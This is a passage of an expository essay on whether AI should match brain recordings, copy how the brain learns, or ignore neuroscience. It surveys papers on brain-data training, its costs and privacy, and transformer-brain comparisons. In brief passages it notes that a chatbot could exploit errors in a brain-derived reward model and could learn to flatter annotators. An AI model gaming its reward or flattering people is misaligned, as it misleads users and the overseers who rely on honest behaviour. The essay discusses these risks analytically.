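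The weight, λ, sets how much performance on the task the developer will give up for a better match with the brain. Suppose a change to the network would cut the brain error by 0.10 and raise the next-word loss by 0.02 (invented figures). With λ at 0.1, the change raises the total loss by 0.01, so training moves away from it. With λ at 1, the change lowers the total by 0.08, so training favors it. The two errors come in different units, so λ is not the share of training devoted to the brain. To separate the effects of brain match and word prediction, *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* accepted a comparison only if both models predicted words about equally well and differed in how well they matched the recordings.

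Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, analysed the trade-off in a case simple enough for algebra. The right answer to the task is a weighted sum of the input's features plus noise, and the recorded brain activity responds to only some combinations of those features. The learner first uses the recordings to estimate which combinations these are. It then learns the task by choosing the weights β that minimise

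$$\frac{1}{n_T}\lVert y - X\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert (I - P)\beta \rVert^2$$

*X* holds the *n*<sub>T</sub> labelled inputs and *y* holds the right answers. *P* picks out the part of β that relies on features the brain responds to. The penalty applies to the rest, (*I* − *P*)β, which relies on features the brain does not respond to.

The recordings help by showing the learner which features to ignore. Lewis and colleagues found that, with large samples, all of the benefit came from features to which the brain does not respond.

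A strong penalty lowers the error when labelled examples are scarce. With more examples, the same penalty raises the error, because the task depends slightly on things that the recorded activity doesn't reflect and the penalty keeps suppressing them. A developer would want to lower the penalty strength λ as task data grow, and with enough task data the share of examples saved falls to zero. Lewis and colleagues also found that fitting recordings unrelated to the task can bring a small gain, because a mild penalty of almost any kind can help a learner with little data. An improvement after training on brain data therefore doesn't by itself show that the network learned anything from the brain.

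### The argument that text is a projection of brain activity

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes training foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, on human brain data alongside text. He writes *B*(*t*) for everything a person's brain does over time, *A*(*t*) for the person's observable actions, including speech and writing, and *B*\*(*t*) for the part of the brain activity that scanners and electrodes record.

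All voluntary actions begin in the brain, so Donoso treats actions, *A*(*t*), as a projection of brain activity, *B*(*t*), that loses some of the information. For example, two people may write the same sentence, one confidently and the other after rejecting several alternatives, and the text won't show the difference. Donoso hypothesizes that *B*\*(*t*), though only a rough picture of brain activity, contains some of what the text leaves out.

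He adds that with unlimited recordings and good enough decoding, one could in principle reconstruct any text that a model trained on. He calls this an unrealistic upper bound and agrees that nobody should scan brains to recover text that already exists. He wants to capture the processes behind the text. When a person picks a word, activity in some brain regions might reflect the reward they expect from it or their confidence in the argument so far, while activity in others might reflect the alternatives they are considering.

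Writing clearly comes from brain activity, but recordings of that activity are much less certain to improve a model. Any extra information in the recordings would have to be detectable despite the noise, and on Pereira2018 even a perfect model could explain only about a tenth of the variance. The information would also have to be relevant to the task, and much of what the brain does during writing, such as regulating breathing, is irrelevant to it.

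Text has advantages that the shadow comparison leaves out. A textbook may be the product of years of revision by several people with access to libraries and experiments, and no recording of one author at work contains all of that.

The argument is weakest for the language network. The 2021 comparison of 43 models suggested that models trained on text already predict most of the explainable variance there. If so, they have little more to learn from recordings of that network. Donoso's two methods therefore focus on other regions, those involved in valuing things and in controlling thought.

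### Reinforcement learning from human brain

Donoso's first method extends reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard stage in training chatbots. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In Donoso's version, annotators wear electrodes or lie in a scanner while they judge. In simpler notation than his, the objective that training maximises is

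$$J = \Big\langle R(x,y) + \alpha V(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} \Big\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean an average over prompts *x* and the model's answers *y* to them. The first term, *R*, is the ordinary reward model's score for the answer.

The second term is new. *V* is a single number derived from activity in brain regions that respond to reward and value, such as the ventral striatum, and α sets how much it counts. Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1.0 and another 0.9, while *V* is 0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second. With α at 0.5, the totals are 1.1 and 1.2, so the model being trained learns to favour the second answer, even though the reward model scored it slightly lower.

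The last term compares *p*, the probability of an answer under the model being trained, with *p*<sub>0</sub>, its probability under a reference copy from before this stage. If the model has become twice as likely to give an answer, the penalty is β log 2, or about 0.69β. Standard training uses the same term to keep a model from drifting far from ordinary language as its reward increases.

A model tries out too many answers in training for anyone to scan a person's reaction to each one. Donoso therefore allows another network to predict the signal, trained on the answers for which recordings exist. In practice, the brain term would then be a second reward model that takes the same text as the first and differs only in its training labels. It could help if brain signals make better labels than ratings do, but like any reward model, it would make mistakes that the chatbot could learn to exploit.

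Interpreting the signal is a harder problem. According to Donoso's account of the literature, the ventral striatum responds to expected reward and is also involved in mental effort, novelty-seeking and the confirmation of a new rule. A rise in activity could therefore mean that the annotator liked the answer or merely that it was unusual. Donoso acknowledges that inferring a mental process from activity in a region "is not straightforward" and suggests recording several regions at once to tell these possibilities apart.

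### Chain of thought from human brain

The second method applies to reasoning. Models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Developers can reward good steps as well as correct final answers, which is known as process supervision. Donoso would record people's brains while they work through problems and add a penalty based on what the recordings suggest about each step:

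$$J = \Big\langle S(x,h,z) - \beta \log \frac{p(z \mid x,h)}{p_0(z \mid x,h)} - \gamma U(x,h,z) \Big\rangle$$

*x* is the problem, *h* the reasoning so far and *z* a possible next step. *S* is the step's score from a reward model trained on people's stated choices, and the middle term again limits drift from a reference model. *U* is computed from activity in frontal regions involved in controlling thought. Donoso takes a high *U* as evidence that the step is unreliable, so the formula subtracts *U*, weighted by γ. If every possible next step gets a heavy penalty, that could trigger the model to go back and try another route.

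People can work on a hard problem for days, while a scanning session lasts a few hours at most. Donoso concedes that signals from short problems may not carry over to long ones. He suggests breaking long problems into short parts, with a separate line of reasoning for each.

The method also assumes that steps a person doubts are likely to be wrong. That is plausible for problems the recorded person can solve. On problems where the model reasons better than the person, the penalty could steer it away from correct steps that the person finds strange.

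### How Donoso would obtain enough data

Donoso does not assume that existing recordings are enough, and he says that available results cannot establish how performance would grow with the amount of brain data. He would start with existing networks that can predict brain responses to new pictures or sentences. Developers could use their predictions as artificial brain data at almost no extra cost. These networks may not cover the regions he cares about, so he would next record new data where it is cheap, for instance by putting electroencephalography (EEG) headsets, which measure electrical activity through the scalp, on annotators who are already rating answers. Later experiments would combine fMRI with EEG so that a model does not learn the quirks of one instrument. He would increase the number and variety of participants only if these experiments worked.

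The paper contains no experiments, and Donoso presents its formulas as a framework rather than as tested algorithms. The closest evidence he cites for the first method is a 2026 study that used EEG signals to align image generation with people's preferences. He works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea that AI developers need brain recordings.

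### When recordings are worth their cost

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long survey of how neuroscience might make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose a test for any such plan. Collecting brain data makes sense if it yields more information per dollar than collecting behavioural data, or if it captures something that behaviour cannot reveal.

Speech conveys information faster than researchers have managed to read it out of the brain. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that speech carries about 39 bits a second and that many other kinds of behaviour carry at most about 10. By their figures, electrodes inside the cortex have reached 13.3 bits a second when decoding speech, but they require surgery. fMRI has reached about 7 when decoding text, and an EEG spelling system has reached 1.3.

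Suppose an hour of scanning costs $500 and an hour of human labelling costs $15. These prices are only illustrative. At 7 bits a second, the scanner yields about 50 bits per dollar. At 10 bits a second, the labeller yields 2,400 bits per dollar, nearly 50 times as many.

Text that people have already written is even cheaper. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, suggest about 500 hours of recordings as a first milestone, because neuroscience data sets of that size have proved widely reusable. At the assumed price, the scanning alone would cost $250,000. A person would hear 4.5 million words in that time, at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute. Caucheteux and King trained their small networks on about 60 times as many words, and large language models now train on trillions of tokens.

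Lewis and colleagues put a limit on what the recordings could be worth. They define an exchange rate ρ as the number of extra labelled examples that would lower the error as much as one brain sample does. It falls as recordings accumulate. With unlimited recordings and abundant task data, their total value levels off at

$$v_T^\infty = \frac{\sigma_y^2 \,(d_x - d_\ell)^2}{d_x \, m^2}$$

labelled examples. Here σ<sub>y</sub>² is the noise in the labels, *d*<sub>x</sub> the number of input features, *d*<sub>ℓ</sub> the number of feature combinations that the recorded activity tracks, and *m* how much of the task depends on things the activity does not reflect. Lewis and colleagues' example, loosely based on fMRI of people looking at pictures, has 4,096 features, 410 combinations and an *m* of 0.05. If the label noise is 1, even unlimited scanning is worth about 1.3 million labelled examples.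 Doubling *m* cuts that to about 330,000.

They also work out when a developer with a large budget should buy any recordings. The condition is that *F*, defined as follows, exceeds 1:

$$F = \frac{c_T}{c_B} \cdot \frac{d_x - d_\ell}{d_x} \cdot \frac{\sigma_y^2}{\delta}$$

The first factor is the price of a label divided by the price of a recorded response, and the second is the share of the input that the brain ignores. The third is roughly how much harder it is to learn the task than to learn the relevant features from the brain. In the fMRI example, recordings are no longer worthwhile once a response costs 20 times as much as a label. Lewis and colleagues assume one response every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour. If labelling goes at the same pace, a response costs 33 times as much as a label at the assumed prices.

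Real networks are far more complicated than this linear model, so its numbers are only a guide. However, Lewis and colleagues deliberately chose conditions that favour brain data. They assumed that the stimulus drives 40% of the variance in a single response, but the noise ceilings for the main language data sets correspond to 10% or less.

Donoso argues that the relevant cost is that of adding an EEG headset to a rating session a company is already paying for. That cost may be small, but EEG also carries little information. Better methods can also reduce the amount of scanning needed. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that training on several people's recordings together cut the fMRI data needed from each new participant by a factor of five. This saving applies to predicting that participant's brain activity, and does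 not necessarily make the recordings more useful for the model's own task.

Recordings have a better chance of passing the other half of Mineault and colleagues' test. The bit rates measure how well a decoder recovers words or movements that a person intends and could have typed or performed. They provide almost no evidence about information that never reaches behaviour. Mineault and colleagues' 2024 survey lists cases where such information might matter, including snap judgements in driving, intuitions about other people, and intentions that don't match what a person does.

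The 2026 paper calls this hidden part of thinking "cognitive dark matter" and argues that AI systems are unreliable where their training data leave it out. One piece of evidence is that models' success rate falls more steeply than people's as tasks get longer. The length of task that the best model completes half the time has grown from four minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours, yet the shape of the decline has barely changed. The authors suspect that models lack something like metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own work and change course. But developers achieved that growth without brain recordings, and the paper allows that ordinary AI research may fix the remaining weaknesses before neuroscience can contribute much.

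Existing recordings also cover the wrong abilities. In a classification of the tasks in 21 intensive brain-imaging data sets, most concerned vision and language, which AI systems already handle well. Experiments on flexibility or social reasoning tend to be small and short. A developer who accepted the argument would have to commission new data on such abilities, and nobody yet knows how much would be enough. The results would also be difficult to check, because researchers have few independent ways to confirm that they are reading a mental state correctly if it leaves no trace in behaviour.

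### The hope that brain-like systems would be safer

Some supporters care more about safety than performance. Mineault and colleagues observe that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that people usually cope with unfamiliar situations, understand what others mean and cooperate. If these traits come from how the brain works, a system built or trained to resemble it might share them. Its mistakes might also be more like people's, and so easier for people to plan around. One vision system labelled a cow as a camel because the cow was standing on sand, an error that no person would make.

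In the same survey, Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, and that high intelligence doesn't make them good. They therefore recommend copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. That requires knowing which features of the brain produce the good traits, which they concede is very hard to predict. They also find no clear demonstration that training on brain data improves a model in a way directly relevant to safety. One attempt they cite, which trained language models on fMRI from people making moral decisions, found no effect, possibly because there was too little data.

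Donoso sees an advantage for reinforcement learning from human brain in the fact that some valuation signals are automatic, because annotators cannot adjust them as they can a rating. But an automatic reaction can be worse than a considered one. For example, an annotator may enjoy a flattering answer but mark it down after noticing the flattery, and a model trained on the first reaction would learn to flatter.

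### Privacy

Brain recordings are more sensitive than most training data. Donoso describes them as an unfiltered product of thought, which people do not choose as they choose their words. He says using them in AI would need stronger consent procedures and protection for freedom of thought. Each person's recordings are also distinctive, so removing names may not make them anonymous.

Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, examine models trained on large collections of brain data, and list training other AI systems among their likely uses. Developers of these models often combine data from commercial headsets with old clinical and research recordings, which hospitals and universities collected under strict rules. Some volunteers gave their data decades ago for a particular study. Hanley and colleagues think that copyright and ownership,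 the usual terms of the debate over training AI on text, fit such data poorly, and suggest moving towards stewardship, dignity and collective governance.

Donoso expects future neuroscience to find new signals in old recordings, and sees this as one of his plan's strengths. It also means that when volunteers sign a consent form, they cannot know what their recordings will later reveal about them.

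## The view that AI should copy how the brain learns, not match its activity

Scoring a network against brain recordings, or training it on them, makes the activity of adult brains the target. Some researchers agree that the brain is the best guide to general intelligence but think AI should copy how it learns instead. An adult's response to a sentence is the product of decades of learning, and these researchers want to copy what made that learning possible: the rules by which connections between neurons change, innate drives such as hunger and curiosity, the brain's basic architecture, and its ability to learn a great deal from little data.

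### The brain as an existence proof

The brain's design is the only one that engineers know leads to general intelligence. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, call the brain the only example of intelligence that everyone accepts, though not necessarily the upper limit. The brain also shows that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts and develop from the experience of one childhood.

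The brain is an existence proof of human-level intelligence, but that doesn't show which of its features matter. Feather and colleagues start from the same premise and want models to match neural activity. Their proposed test requires a model's internal representations, as well as its behaviour, to be as close to a brain's as one individual's are to another's. The conclusion that AI should copy the brain's learning instead also depends on the assumption that current AI falls short at learning.

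Critics often object that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, a position paper by 27 neuroscientists and AI researchers, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) reply that the pioneers of aviation did study birds. They add that aeronautical engineers aren't trying to match birds, whereas AI researchers are trying to match people. An engineer who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would have good reason to study how birds do it. The reply is strongest for abilities that animals already have, such as moving through a cluttered world, and weaker for work such as programming, which evolution never selected for.

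The same paper appeals to history. Convolutional networks, which made modern image recognition possible, derive from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the cat's visual cortex. For the wider record, the paper cites *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 review by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and three colleagues. DeepMind's early work fitted this history well. Its 2013 program for playing Atari games stored past experiences and replayed them, as the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, appears to do. It also used a form of temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from the error in its own forecasts:

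$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here *V*(*s*) is the program's estimate of the total future reward from its present situation, *r* is the reward it receives at the next step, and *V*(*s*′) is its estimate of the reward from then on. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the program's estimate is 5, it receives no reward, and it arrives in a situation with an estimate of 7. With γ at 0.9, the error δ is 0 + 6.3 − 5 = 1.3, so the program raises its original estimate. The responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel δ.

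It is less clear that AI researchers got this idea from the brain. Zador and colleagues say that research on animal learning directly inspired reinforcement learning. But Adam Marblestone, one of their co-authors and a former member of DeepMind's neuroscience team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the computer scientist Richard Sutton invented temporal-difference learning separately (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*). Patel thinks researchers tend to find something that works in artificial networks and then notice that the brain does something similar. If he is right, neuroscience has mostly confirmed good ideas after the fact, which makes it less useful for finding the next one.

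### The embodied Turing test

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. Zador and colleagues propose an embodied Turing test, which an artificial animal would pass if its behaviour could not be told apart from a real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers would start with simple animals such as worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates. They could do most of this in simulation, using virtual bodies with realistic muscles and skeletons, and compare the results with detailed recordings of how real animals move.

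Zador and colleagues argue that AI should match animals first, because perception and movement have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. They infer that matching animals would take much more work than getting from there to human-level intelligence.

Language models have made that inference harder to defend, because they became good at reasoning and programming without first learning to move. The time evolution took to produce an ability is evidently a poor guide to how hard it will be to engineer. Some of the paper's examples are also dated. One is a self-driving car that might treat an empty plastic bag as an obstacle to avoid at all costs, but driverless taxis now carry passengers through ordinary city traffic.

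The test also measures only behaviour, so an enormous network trained on millions of hours of simulated dam-building might pass the beaver's test without learning as a beaver does. To favour brain-like learning, researchers would have to limit how much practice each system gets. That would fit the paper's emphasis on animals being born with most of the skills they need or acquiring them quickly.

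### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a more specific proposal about what to copy, which Marblestone explains in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. Like an untrained network, it can do little that is useful at birth and builds a model of the world through experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate. It produces the rewards and other signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns.

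A reward for only survival and reproduction would come too late for an animal to learn from it. Byrnes and Marblestone think evolution therefore built in many intermediate rewards, for things like food, warmth, play, exploration and social contact. On this account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another because their steering subsystems reward different things, although their learning subsystems are much alike.

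The difficult part is explaining how innate rewards become attached to ideas that evolution could not have anticipated. A fixed circuit can detect something small and dark moving quickly towards the body, but it can't respond to the meaning of the sentence "there's a spider on your back". Byrnes proposes that the brain contains many predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. When a spider skitters towards someone, an innate circuit makes the person flinch, and a Thought Assessor learns to predict the flinch from the preceding activity in the learning subsystem. Neurons whose activity helps the prediction keep their connections to the Thought Assessor, while the connections of other neurons weaken. Neurons that represent spiders keep theirs, so hearing about a spider can eventually set off the same reaction. Shame at a mistake in front of an admired colleague could arise in the same way,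 even though the steering subsystem has no representation of colleagues.

Marblestone says the theory is far from validated in its details, but he cites three findings that support it. In mice, a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory puts the innate circuits. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to a different part of the fly's centre for associative learning. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons signal how close a note came to the song the bird is copying, and these error signals go quiet when the bird sings to a mate. The songbird result is the strongest evidence, because the bird's brain must compute the reward from a memory of the song. The cell counts are weaker evidence, since the hypothalamus and brainstem also regulate temperature, hormones and breathing, which may require many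 specialised cells whether or not they steer learning.

The genome's small size is a more general reason to look for compact rules. The human genome has about three billion letters with four possible values each, or roughly 750 megabytes. A brain with a hundred billion neurons, each connected to thousands of others, has over 100 trillion connections, so the genome cannot specify them one by one. It could hold a plan for a repetitive cortex, a learning rule and a few thousand innate rewards, which Patel compares to lines of code. But the calculation doesn't show that rewards are the important part, because a clever learning rule would also fit in the genome.

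Marblestone emphasizes rewards because he thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but neglected training signals. A language model starts with a single objective, but he suspects that evolution gave different brain areas different objectives, which switch on at different stages of development. He also suggests that any area of the cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model is trained only to predict what comes next.

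Byrnes's main concern is safety. According to a summary of his *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he regards designing reward functions as the central unsolved problem for brain-like systems. Marblestone says Byrnes worries that a system may need far fewer innate drives to be highly capable than to have anything like human ethics. Engineers who copied the brain's learning but not its social instincts could therefore build a very capable system that did not care about people. Brain-like learning alone would not bring the safety benefits that some supporters of brain similarity hope for.

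### Words heard and tokens read

Even Caucheteux and King's small networks trained on more words than a child hears, and large language models train on far more. A child hears about 100 million words by age ten, according to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* Companies with the strongest models rarely publish how much text they train on, but Meta said in 2024 that it had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as a child hears by age ten.

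That ratio exaggerates the brain's advantage, because the two learners learn different things. Llama 3 can write programs and answer questions about medicine and law in several languages, which no ten-year-old can do. The 100 million figure comes from work in the MIT neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory, which found that language models become proficient after about that many words. Llama 3 probably uses much of the remaining text to learn things beyond ordinary language.

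Children also learn from much more than words. The venture capital firm GV, which has invested in a company working on data efficiency, says in *Better Wings* that AI developers train models on more data than a person perceives in a lifetime. That is true of words but doubtful for perception as a whole. On a common estimate, one eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A child awake for 14 hours a day would receive about 230 terabytes through that eye by age ten, while 15 trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each. But most of the visual signal is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to talk, so vision can't fully explain why children need fewer words than models do.

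Zador has another explanation, that newborns benefit from what evolution has already learned. In a podcast interview for The Transmitter (2024), he looked to evolution and development for ways to make AI more data-efficient. The genome is too small to hold a large store of facts, so evolution probably passes on biases about what to notice and how to learn from it. Engineers could use these biases if neuroscientists could identify them.

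The brain also uses less energy. Zador and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours. A 20-watt brain would take about 5,700 years to use that much. But developers can copy a trained model and run it for millions of people, while every person has to learn from scratch. Marblestone considers the brain's obvious disadvantage to be that nobody can copy it.

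### What a brain score would miss

If this view is right, a model could predict neural activity almost perfectly and still lack the brain's way of learning. GPT2-xl, which came close to the noise ceiling on Pereira2018, may already be an example. It was trained on far more text than any child hears, and its weights were fixed before it processed the test sentences, so it learned nothing lasting from them. Conversely, a system that learned exactly as people do, but from very different experiences, might predict human recordings badly.

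Marblestone would describe a brain the way engineers describe an artificial network, by its architecture, learning rule, starting state and objectives. He does not think neuroscientists need to work out how the cortex represents the Golden Gate Bridge, because the brain learns that representation. Byrnes similarly argues in *“Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” series just finished* that understanding the brain well enough to build something like it is far easier than understanding it completely, just as training an image-recognition network is easier than explaining how the trained network works.

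Supporters of this view therefore want different data than people who train models on brain recordings do. Marblestone's priority is the connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, because it could narrow down which learning rules the brain might be using. He says that one estimate put the first complete map of a mouse brain at several billion dollars, and that E11 Bio, a group his organisation supports, hopes to cut the cost to the low tens of millions. A human brain is about 1,000 times larger, so at $10 million to $30 million per mouse-sized piece, mapping one would cost $10 billion to $30 billion. Instead of a whole human brain, he would settle for maps of a whole mouse brain, the human steering subsystem and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts.

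### The record of scaling

The main argument against this programme is that AI has recently advanced largely without it. In 2019 Sutton drew a "bitter lesson" from the history of AI, that simple, general methods using enormous amounts of computing power and data had beaten systems built on hand-crafted ideas, including ideas from the brain. Transformers, which owe little to neuroscience, then improved steadily as developers made them larger. Developers needed no theory of the steering subsystem to build models that can complete longer tasks.

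Marblestone told Patel that he had no strong claim that language models can't reach general intelligence, and that he had not really worked on AI since they took off. His doubts rest partly on how little they resemble the brain, which is a weak reason unless resemblance matters. He also accepts that brain maps would make little difference if transformative AI arrived within a few years, though he expects it to take around ten. *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with the neuroscientist David Sussillo, another of Zador's co-authors, also places any further help from neuroscience in the long term.

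He counters that scaling has settled questions about architecture and learning rules but has left training signals largely unexplored. This is only partly convincing. Developers now also reward language models for solving mathematics problems and passing software tests, and the gains support his claim that training signals matter, but engineers devised those rewards without help from neuroscience. Thousands of specialised innate rewards also look much like the hand-crafted detail that Sutton warns against, unless a system can discover the rewards for itself.

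Another defence is that brain-inspired methods have not had a comparable chance. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, argues that commercial investment is concentrated on transformers, leaving alternatives underexplored. The Astera Institute, which he co-founded and which employs Byrnes, has committed more than $1 billion over ten years to AI research under George, formerly of Google DeepMind. Astera (2025) also announced at least $600 million over a decade for a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who signed the 2022 position paper. These budgets are large for neuroscience but small compared with the spending of leading AI companies.

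Private investors are backing similar ideas. Flourish, a start-up that studies real neurons and their connections in search of the brain's "core algorithm", raised $500 million in June 2026. According to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026), it aims to build an AI system that runs on 20 to 50 watts, but had not yet shown a working system that matched its ambitions. Flapping Airplanes, the company GV invested in, is trying to build models that learn without massive data sets. It raised $180 million in seed funding, according to Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026).

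The most concrete success any of these funders cites is older and much narrower. At his earlier company, Vicarious, George built a system that broke text-based CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters websites use to keep out bots. McCaleb says it did so with human-like data efficiency.

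## The view that human-level AI need not resemble the brain

Some researchers think the success of transformers suggests that human-level AI need not resemble the brain, either in its activity or in how it learns. They argue that the transformer architecture already works in ways that brains apparently do not, and that evolution shaped the brain under limits that don't apply to a data centre.

### How transformers differ from brains

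Dean Buonomano, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues from architecture in The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*. He expects AI to develop separately from neuroscience, as computer science did. John von Neumann's 1945 paper on computer design cited only one other work, a mathematical theory of neurons, but the field then moved away from neuroscience. Buonomano accepts that AI has drawn heavily on neuroscience, starting with the idea that a network stores what it learns in the strength of its connections, but he points to several features of transformers as evidence that the two will diverge.

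The cortex is full of recurrent loops, which feed activity from one moment into the next. Recurrent networks use such loops to carry a running summary, but transformers have none, and their activity only moves up through the layers. Recurrent networks seemed the most promising approach to speech and language until the first transformer appeared in 2017, but they were hard to train because the error signal from the end of a text has to travel back through every step to reach the beginning. If, for illustration, each step shrank the signal to 90% of its size, less than 0.003% would be left after 100 steps. If each step enlarged it by 10%, it would grow almost 14,000-fold. A transformer avoids this problem by connecting each word directly to the earlier ones.

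Transformers also run in discrete steps, whereas a neuron's state changes continuously, and brains use such changes to keep time. *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics* (Middlebrooks, 2025) describes an experiment in which slices of brain tissue, kept alive in a dish, learned to predict when a pulse of light would arrive. A transformer tags each token with its position in the text, so it represents order but not duration, and it has no internal clock. Buonomano notes that ChatGPT can't wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it runs a separate program to count the time.

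People hold the last few words they heard in working memory, partly as continuing neural activity. A transformer keeps recent words in its input. It produces a token, adds it to the end of the text, and processes the longer text to produce the next one. In practice, the software saves its intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and these saved results are a kind of memory. But they include a separate entry for every token in the text, while human working memory holds only a few items.

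Attention, the operation that gives transformers their power, is the hardest to reconcile with neurons. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query *q* and another token's key *k* determines how much of the other token's value *v* the network mixes in. Leaving out a scaling constant, the result is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{k_i \cdot q}}{\sum_j e^{k_j \cdot q}}$$

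Suppose a query's match scores with three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. Raising *e* to these powers gives 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add to 11.1. Dividing each by this total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two-thirds of the result comes from the first token.

Most operations in a neural network multiply activity by a stored weight. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, can do this because its strength is the weight. But the product of *k* and *q* multiplies two activities, both of which change with every sentence. Buonomano calls this "at best, an awkward mathematical operation to implement with neurons". Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023), in *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, note that dividing by the sum is also difficult because it requires all the matches at once, although the tokens arrived at different times and their signals may be in different places.

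The shared term "attention" is also misleading, because in psychology it means favouring some information based on what a person expects or intends, whereas in a transformer it measures how strongly the words in a text relate to one another.

Buonomano concludes that the brain is only one way to create intelligence. He told Middlebrooks that he was agnostic about whether AI needs neuroscience to advance, but that it might for "the next level".

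The success of transformers also depends on the hardware and training methods that developers happen to have. Ohmae and Ohmae (2026) write in *Brain-AI convergence* that language AI moved away from recurrent networks because they made poor use of graphics chips, which do many calculations in parallel. Zador and colleagues add that engineers lack an efficient way to train recurrent networks, while brains seem to have one. Transformers therefore show that a system can handle language very well without recurrence, but not that recurrence is a worse design.

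### Could neurons compute attention?

Several researchers have tried to show that the gap between transformers and the brain is smaller than it looks. Kozachkov and colleagues designed a network that combines neurons with astrocytes, brain cells that biologists long regarded as mere support for neurons. A single human astrocyte can touch between 270,000 and 2 million synapses. In the network's writing phase, each incoming token strengthens the connections between the neurons active at the time, which stores the token's key together with its value. Meanwhile, the astrocyte's own connections accumulate a total of all the keys. In the reading phase, a new query retrieves each value in proportion to how well the query matches its key. The astrocyte weakens all the synapses by the same factor, which performs the division in the transformer's attention formula. The network's output closely approximates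 a transformer's.

Ellwood (2024), in *Short-term Hebbian learning can implement transformer-like attention*, proposes a mechanism that does not need astrocytes. A synapse briefly becomes much stronger when the signals arriving at it coincide with the receiving neuron's own activity, so the input that matches best controls that neuron for a short time. This allows hundreds of comparisons per query, far fewer than a language model makes with a long document. *Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics* (2026) derives the attention weights from competition between stored memories for a resource that astrocytes control.

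König and Negrello (2026), in *The neuroscience of transformers*, map the parts of a transformer onto a cortical column, a small vertical unit of the cortex. They suggest, for example, that signals from higher brain areas act as queries and signals from neighbouring columns as keys. They present this as a hypothesis and list ways the cortex differs from a transformer. Cortical columns are strongly recurrent and receive feedback while they work. Input from the eyes makes up only 10–15% of the synapses on the neurons that receive it, and most of the rest come from within the cortex. They predict that neurons in the same column will respond alike to simple images but differently when the scene or task is complex, and say that repeated failures of such predictions would seriously challenge their mapping.

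A transformer adds each output to its input, and this growing input may also have a counterpart in the brain. In *Are brains and AI converging?*, Sejnowski compares this feedback with the loop between the cortex and the basal ganglia, deeper structures that help to generate sequences of actions and thoughts.

All of this shows only that neurons might compute something like attention. Kozachkov and colleagues worked out a second mechanism, without astrocytes, and left it to experiments to decide between the two. If one of these proposals is right, transformers are more like the brain than Buonomano thinks. His practical point would still hold, because engineers took at most the general idea of attention from the study of minds and brains, and built the mechanism without knowing how neurons could carry it out.

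### The limits that shaped the brain

The second argument does not depend on the existence of transformers. Thomas Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, makes it most fully in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). He argues that people have limited time to learn, have a fixed amount of computing power, and cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. Much of what looks like a feature of intelligence in general may be a way of coping with these limits.

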